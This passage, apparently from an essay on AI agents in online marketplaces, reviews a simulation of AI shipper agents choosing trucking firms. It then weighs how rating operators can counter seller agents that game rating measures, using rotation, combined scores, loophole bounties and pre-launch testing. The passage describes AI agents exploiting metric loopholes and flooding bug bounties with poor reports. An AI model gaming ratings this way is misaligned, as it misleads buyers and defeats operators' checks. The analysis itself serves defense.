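Copies may also stop acting alike before the operator intervenes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which 50 AI agents, called shippers, each needed a truck every day for 30 days. The shippers saw a list of up to 20 trucking companies with their prices, capacities and customer ratings, and ranked three of the companies. A company that ran out of capacity turned away the remaining shippers, and companies with too much demand raised their prices the next day. The companies followed fixed rules and did not game anything, so the study is about agents agreeing on whom to hire rather than on an exploit.

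When all the shippers ran on GPT-5.4 mini and saw all 20 companies, the three most popular companies got 79% of first choices on the first day. This share fell steadily during the first week and settled at 42%, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random. In one run, the most popular company's price reached its upper limit within 13 days, and the company's share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12%.

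Capacity did more of this than price. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust at half or a fifth of the normal speed, the favorite lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share. Changing the ratings made no detectable difference. The final share of the top three companies was 46% with live customer ratings, 43% with ratings frozen at their starting values, and 46% when shippers saw each company's true reliability. But reliability had no effect on deliveries in the simulation, so shippers lost nothing by ignoring it. With ten runs per version, the experiment could also have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points.

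The adjustment raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their gain from trading. Telling shippers how much capacity each company had left worked much better. The final share of the top three fell to 29%, and the shippers' gain was 0.41 instead of 0.19, because crowding never built up.

Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect. The final share was 41% instead of 46%, a difference too small to tell from chance with five runs. Agents on all three models had the same favorite on the first day. This was a weak test of diversity, because all the shippers had the same instructions apart from their stated priority. Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day agreement as an upper bound for companies that each build their own agents.

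The result applies to exploits that lose value as more sellers use them. Only one seller can be at the top of a listing, so sellers who all buy reviews to get there make each other's reviews less effective, and some will look for another method. This doesn't happen if the marketplace pays a fixed reward to every seller above a set score. An operator could create congestion on purpose, for example by limiting how many reviews from new accounts count each day.

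But spreading out, which helps a freight market, may hurt the operator of a rating. When sellers leave a crowded loophole for others, they replace one conspicuous exploit with many less noticeable ones, which is why the figure in the example rose from 500 agent-days to 5,200. If copies disperse over the first week, as the shippers did, an operator who repairs the first loophole within five days stops most of them before they spread out. An operator who takes a month may have as long a queue of loopholes to repair as with a diverse population.

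### Rotating and combining measures

An operator can replace the measure before many sellers have learned to game it. Suppose sellers search independently, and each finds a way to game a new measure at a rate of 1% per day. After 30 days, 26% of them are gaming it, so if the operator introduces a new measure every 30 days, the share never goes higher. But if they search a hundred times as fast, 95% are gaming the measure after three days, and replacing it monthly achieves almost nothing. Rotation therefore works much better against slow searchers than against fast ones or copies that share their finds. The operator would also need a supply of good measures, each of which might have loopholes that no one has tested for, and buyers could no longer compare this month's rating with last month's.

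Choosing at random each week among four existing measures is easier. An exploit for one of them pays off only one week in four, so a seller can profitably spend only a quarter as much on finding it. This lower limit matters when a search costs $10, but hardly at all when it costs ten cents.

Combining measures can mean averaging them or using the lowest. If an exploit adds two points to one of four measures, the average rises by half a point, but the lowest rises only if the seller was weakest on that measure. To be sure of a gain, a seller has to game all four. If each search targets one measure and has a 10% chance of success, this takes 40 searches on average instead of 10 for a single measure. At 5.5 cents per search, the price with the cheap model in the previous section's example, the cost rises from 55 cents to $2.20. Using the lowest score is therefore a real obstacle only if at least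 one measure resists nearly all attempts. It also penalizes good sellers who have one unlucky result.

How well a resistant measure works depends on how similar the sellers are. If all sellers are copies of one model that can't game delivery times, then a rating based on each seller's lowest score stops all of them once it includes delivery times. In a diverse population, some sellers can probably game each measure, but the lowest score still protects the rating as long as few can game every measure and sellers don't share methods. Averaging the scores doesn't protect the rating, because a seller can then gain by gaming any one measure.

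Using several measures also makes uniform gaming easier to notice. If all sellers game the same measure, it rises without the other three, so the operator knows which one to check. If different sellers game different measures, all four rise together, which might just mean that sellers have improved.

### Paying for reports of loopholes

A marketplace could pay sellers to report loopholes instead of using them. A seller will accept if the reward is larger than what the exploit would still earn. Suppose a loophole is worth $20 a day. A seller who expects to keep it secret for a hundred days would want more than $2,000, but one who expects another copy of the same model to report it within five days gives up only about $100 and would accept $150. Rewards can be smaller in a uniform population because sellers can't expect to keep a loophole secret for long.

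Handling the reports takes work. Even if the operator pays only the first person to report a loophole, a hundred copies may send a hundred reports. A reward for reports is also a proxy, because the operator wants working loopholes closed but pays for messages that describe them, and AI agents can write plausible messages for almost nothing. Bug bounties have had this problem. TechRadar reported that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty program in January because of a flood of poor AI reports, and that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in shared software, stopped paying.

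The kernel's rules suggest a way to keep rewards workable. The operator could require each report to include a demonstration that runs automatically on a copy of the marketplace, and reject any report without one before a person reads it. It could also charge a small deposit and return it for valid reports, so that even bad reports that are very cheap to produce would cost their senders something.

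The operator could also publish a list of known loopholes so that people stop reporting them. If all the sellers run on one model and can find the loopholes anyway, they learn little from the list. If the sellers are diverse, all hundred learn and use an exploit that only five knew before the operator repairs it, so the operator should repair each loophole before listing it.

### Testing with the models that sellers use

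The operator can also search for loopholes before the sellers find them, as kernel maintainers already do with bugs. Kroah-Hartman runs an AI bug-finding system on his own desktop, then writes the fix, takes responsibility for it and submits it publicly. The operator of a rating has to decide which models to test with, because the sellers' own model will find the loopholes the sellers are most likely to find, while a different model will find ones they tend to miss.

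The four-loophole example, in which A and B each tend to miss the two loopholes the other finds easily, shows when each choice is better. The table gives the average number of loopholes a seller finds in a single search after the operator has run some searches before launch and repaired everything it found.

| Searches by the operator | Seller uses A | Seller uses B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 |
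| 2 by A | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 1 by A, 1 by B | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 6 by A | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 3 by A, 3 by B | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 by A | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 5 by A, 5 by B | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If every seller uses A and the operator can run only a few tests, it should use A. With ten tests, the mix is better even against sellers who all use A, because the earlier tests with A have already removed the flaws A finds easily. If the operator doesn't know which model sellers use, or expects them to switch, the mix is safer even with few tests. Ten tests with A alone leave the rating more exposed to a seller using B than one test with each model does.

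Since both models cost little to run, an operator would normally run many more than ten tests, and the best plan is to start with the sellers' model and then try others. The tests should also vary the instructions, because a model's instructions can change what it finds as much as the choice of model does. The operator should repeat the tests when a capable new model comes out, since it can give many sellers the same ability on the same day.

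Testing can also help order the queue. Tarreau's experiment with his own model in effect tested how easy a bug was to find. An operator who learns of a loophole can run the sellers' models on the rating ten times each, without mentioning the loophole, and count how many runs find it. If eight runs out of ten find it, it is probably in wide use already or soon will be, and should go to the front of the queue. If no run finds it, the operator can put it further back and keep it out of public lists. But ten runs will miss a loophole that one search in ten would find 35% of the time, so a seller who searches often may still know it.
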